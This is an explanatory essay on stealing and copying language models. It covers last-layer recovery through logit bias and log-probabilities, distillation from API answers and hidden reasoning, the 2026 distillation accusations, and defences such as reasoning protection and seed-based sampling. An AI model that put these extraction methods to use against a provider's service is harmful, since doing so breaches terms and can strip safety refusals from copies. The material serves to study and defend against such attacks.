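Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so an attacker can estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt many times, but this is slow. If a token has a probability of 0.2 of coming first in the answer, the share of 1,600 answers that begin with it will typically be within about 0.01 of the true value. A token with a probability of one in a million will come first in only about one of every million answers. Later tokens are even harder to estimate because the answers soon diverge, so each later token follows different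 text.

A bigger difference is that text can include reasoning. A label for a mathematics problem might be "42", which many wrong methods could also produce. An answer that sets out each step shows the copy which method to use, and every step is a training example. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the provider may keep it private and return a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls this protected reasoning and explains that it can contain information missing from the final answer, which makes it especially valuable for training. As with an image classifier's probabilities, the provider has already computed the hidden reasoning and only has to decide whether customers may see it.

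### Stealing the last layer

Token probabilities can reveal some of a language model's exact parameters. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models through the public API. Their attack depends on the shape of that layer. The rest of the model turns a prompt $x$ into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden state $g(x)$. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to get one logit for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

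$$z = W\,g(x)$$

The hidden state is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a public model, the hidden state's length $h$ is 4,096 and the vocabulary size $l$ is 32,000. The 32,000 logits therefore can't all vary independently.

In a toy model with five tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, the logits are always $a$ times the first column of $W$ plus $b$ times the second, so every possible logit vector lies on a plane in five-dimensional space. An attacker who has two logit vectors pointing in different directions can write any third as a combination of them. In a real model of width $h$, the attacker collects logit vectors for more than $h$ random prompts and counts how many are independent, which gives $h$. Rounding errors make the remaining vectors look slightly independent, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the size of the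 independent parts. Carlini and colleagues estimated the width of six public models this way and were off by at most one on five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

An attacker can recover $W$ from the same answers, but only up to an unknown invertible $h \times h$ matrix $G$. Replacing $W$ with $WG$ and $g(x)$ with $G^{-1}g(x)$ leaves every logit unchanged, much as rescaling a ReLU neuron does for its network's outputs.

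### Getting the logits from a restricted API

No production service known to Carlini and colleagues returned all its logits. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the five highest probabilities, and it also let customers add a chosen number, the logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Customers use this setting to make a model favour or avoid certain words. An attacker can use it to push any token into the top five. If $R$ is the token that normally comes first and the attacker adds a bias $B$ to token $i$, the difference between their original logits is

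$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B,$$

where $y_R$ and $y_i$ are the log-probabilities that the service returns. With a bias of 20, for example, the service might return −12 for $R$ and almost exactly 0 for $i$. The original logits then differed by 8. Each query gives this difference for four tokens.

Carlini and colleagues also worked out what the attack would cost if the service returned less.

| Service returns | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
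|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability, with a bias of only 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Text only, with logit bias | 3.7 | 18.0 |

In the last row, the attacker adjusts the biases until a tiny change makes a different token the most likely one. This is bisection again, but the attacker varies the logit bias instead of an image. The attack needs about 15 times as many queries when the probabilities are hidden, but it still works. None of these methods works without the logit bias.

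With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

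OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The recovered layers of ada and babbage were nearly identical to the real ones, apart from the unknown matrix $G$. But the last layer is a small part of a model, with 131 million weights in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, less than 2 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the layers before it. The attacks on ReLU networks can't help, because they make tiny numerical changes to the input, which an attacker can't do with words.

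In 2023, OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for the tokens in the customer's own prompt. After Carlini and colleagues later reported their attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities. Each of these changes would limit honest customers, some of whom use the bias to control the format of an answer.

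### Training on another model's text

Attackers who want a language model's abilities don't need its parameters. They can collect its answers and train their own model on them, a practice the industry calls distillation, even when the provider has forbidden it. The loss is the hard-label loss from the standard attack, added up over the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of each answer:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

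Here $q$ is the probability that the copy gives to the victim's token. The copy usually starts as a pretrained language model. Attackers often continue with reinforcement learning, in which the copy attempts tasks and training makes rewarded outputs, such as correct solutions, more likely.

Suitable inputs are much easier to find for language models than for image classifiers, because anyone can write a sensible question, and a language model can write thousands more. A general-purpose model also gives useful answers on nearly any subject, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which inputs its training data contained. A company with its own chatbot already has its users' prompts. The attacker therefore doesn't need to train a generator to find inputs on which the copy and the target disagree, or to estimate the target's gradients.

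Copying a narrow skill takes few examples. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on tens of thousands of samples from the API of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and the resulting model did very well on complex mathematics problems.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the first detailed account of such copying on a large scale. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service.

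| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What the prompts allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek's alleged grading tasks would have supplied rewards for reinforcement learning, which shows that an attacker can use a victim's judgements as well as its answers. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses, request metadata and information from industry partners, and expresses high confidence in them. The post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

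In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named more companies in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

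The advisory must be wrong about either the dates or the models. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1 came out.

On September 30, OpenAI made its own accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts in July to obtain protected reasoning. The company attributes the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on two days, but these were attempts, and it isn't sure that one actor was behind them all. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation.

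Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has publicly rejected the American claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI. The article also raises the objection that American companies trained their models on pirated books and scraped articles. This objection concerns whether those companies are entitled to complain, not whether the copying happened. Some American executives defend distillation, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who called it an important principle of open-source AI and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage.

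Independent evidence of distillation is suggestive at best. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports on a study by researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions, in which Kimi K3 responded to some prompts with text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and an American one showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers say their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

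### What hidden reasoning is worth to a copy

OpenAI tested how much a student model benefits from a teacher's hidden reasoning, beyond the text that customers see. The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same pretrained model. One received the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer sees, and the other received the exact reasoning. OpenAI then trained both with a small amount of reinforcement learning.

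OpenAI tested the students on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in browser software. The scores below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). The budget is the amount of output, in weighted tokens, that the student could use for each task.

| Test | Stage | Budget | Visible text | Exact reasoning |
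|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench | After | about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |

At the largest budget, the student given exact reasoning clearly outscored the one given only visible text. But after reinforcement learning, the student with only visible text still reached 73 percent of the other's score on ExploitBench and 80 percent on SEC-bench Pro, where it had started at barely a ninth.

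After reinforcement learning, exact reasoning helped only at the largest budget tested, and the other student did better with smaller budgets, according to a Spanish report, OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Perhaps a student that has learned to reason at length runs out of tokens before it finishes. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit how much cyber capability a copy gains, and plans to repeat the study with other students and training methods. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it published the results that count against the conclusion.

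Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) were less optimistic two months earlier. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that researchers usually test defences right after distillation, although a real attacker would go on to reinforcement learning. When they added that step, data easily available from current APIs improved reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. They think a defence is likely to fail if it reveals enough to roughly reconstruct the victim's reasoning.

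Both studies found that reinforcement learning can make up for much of what the provider withholds, but they reached different conclusions about whether a gap remains. Both conclusions may be right, since OpenAI used only a light round of reinforcement learning and found its gap in cybersecurity tasks with a very large budget, where a few sentences of summary may leave out a lot.

### Defending the text

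To defend against model stealing, a provider that returns only text can keep the model's reasoning hidden, change the answers or limit who gets them. It can't round or distort probabilities, because it doesn't return any.

OpenAI reports large improvements in the first of these. In its internal tests, attempts to obtain the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. For the answer in progress, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the tests don't show how much each contributed. Anthropic announced in October that its measures had cut the amount of reasoning taken from its platform by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, and that they wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. 日本時事新聞 points out that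 OpenAI gave no such figure. Both companies' measures forced some developers to redesign their software. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, even hiding the reasoning perfectly would leave attackers with enough material, because customers still see the answers and summaries.

The American agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. Like the false answers of Adaptive Misinformation and D-ADD, this can harm honest customers who resemble attackers.

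Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, propose a defence that avoids this problem by changing only the random numbers used to pick tokens. It aims at attackers who spread their queries over many accounts, the weakness that PRADA and D-ADD share. For each request, the service works as follows:

1. It puts the prompt into a group of prompts with similar meanings.
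2. It counts how many times this account has sent a prompt from that group.
3. It calculates the starting point for its random numbers, called the seed, from the group, the count and a secret key.
4. It generates the answer in the usual way with that seed.

An account never gets the same seed twice, so each customer sees answers with exactly the usual probabilities. But two accounts that send similar prompts get the same seeds, and therefore related answers. In the simplest case, where every request is the same, an attacker with $K$ accounts and $T$ queries per account collects only $T$ different answers instead of $KT$. The bound on the gap between the copy's error on its training data and its error on new data then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With 100 accounts and 1,000 queries each, the attacker gets 100,000 answers but only 1,000 different ones, so the bound is ten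 times as large as it would be with 100,000 different answers.

Real prompts differ, so the loss is smaller and depends on how many kinds of prompt the task involves. Diao and colleagues tested the method with a large Qwen model as the victim and three smaller models as copies, and it made the copies less accurate at mathematics and programming. The method suits narrow campaigns like those Anthropic describes, which use many accounts to copy the same few skills. It has little effect when the victim gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step, because different seeds would produce the same answer anyway. It also makes two honest customers who ask the same question more likely to get matching answers. Neither would notice this alone, but two students who handed in the answers as essays might.

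### What remains hard to copy

Prompts are easy to write, but they may miss many of the model's skills. An attacker can request thousands of solutions to mathematics problems, but a general-purpose model has far more skills than anyone can list, and the copy learns little about those that no prompt exercises. Rare classes cause the same problem when copying a classifier, except that a classifier has a fixed number of classes. Diao and colleagues note that copying a model's general abilities takes much more data than copying one skill.

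Tests of Kimi K3 are consistent with this but can't confirm it. British and American government institutes found that it scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target system in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A copy would probably lag in this way if its makers had collected few examples of the hardest attacks, but so would a model trained independently with less computing power. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 is a copy.

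A company can afford the queries. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's account returned 1,000 tokens, at a price of $10 per million tokens, the total would be $160,000, a small fraction of the $2.7 million that exact recovery of a small clothing or digit classifier would have cost. Training the copy is a further expense. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that a copy's abilities depend on both the computing power available to train it and the number of outputs collected.

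Fidelity is difficult even to define for text because the victim model often gives different answers to the same prompt. If it chooses between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, two runs make the same choice only 52 percent of the time. If an answer contains ten such independent choices, two runs match completely about once in 700 attempts. A fair test would have to compare probabilities, which a text-only service does not return. The studies by OpenAI, Huang and colleagues, and Javaheri and colleagues instead measure whether the copy can do the tasks, which is closer to accuracy.

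An attacker doing reconnaissance needs to know whether the copy and the victim fail on the same prompts, and benchmark scores don't show this. Low fidelity also matters for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that a copy can acquire a model's dangerous skills without its tendency to refuse harmful requests. An attacker who collects only helpful answers has no refusals to train on, so the copy could match the victim on every programming test and still respond quite differently to a request for help with a cyberattack.
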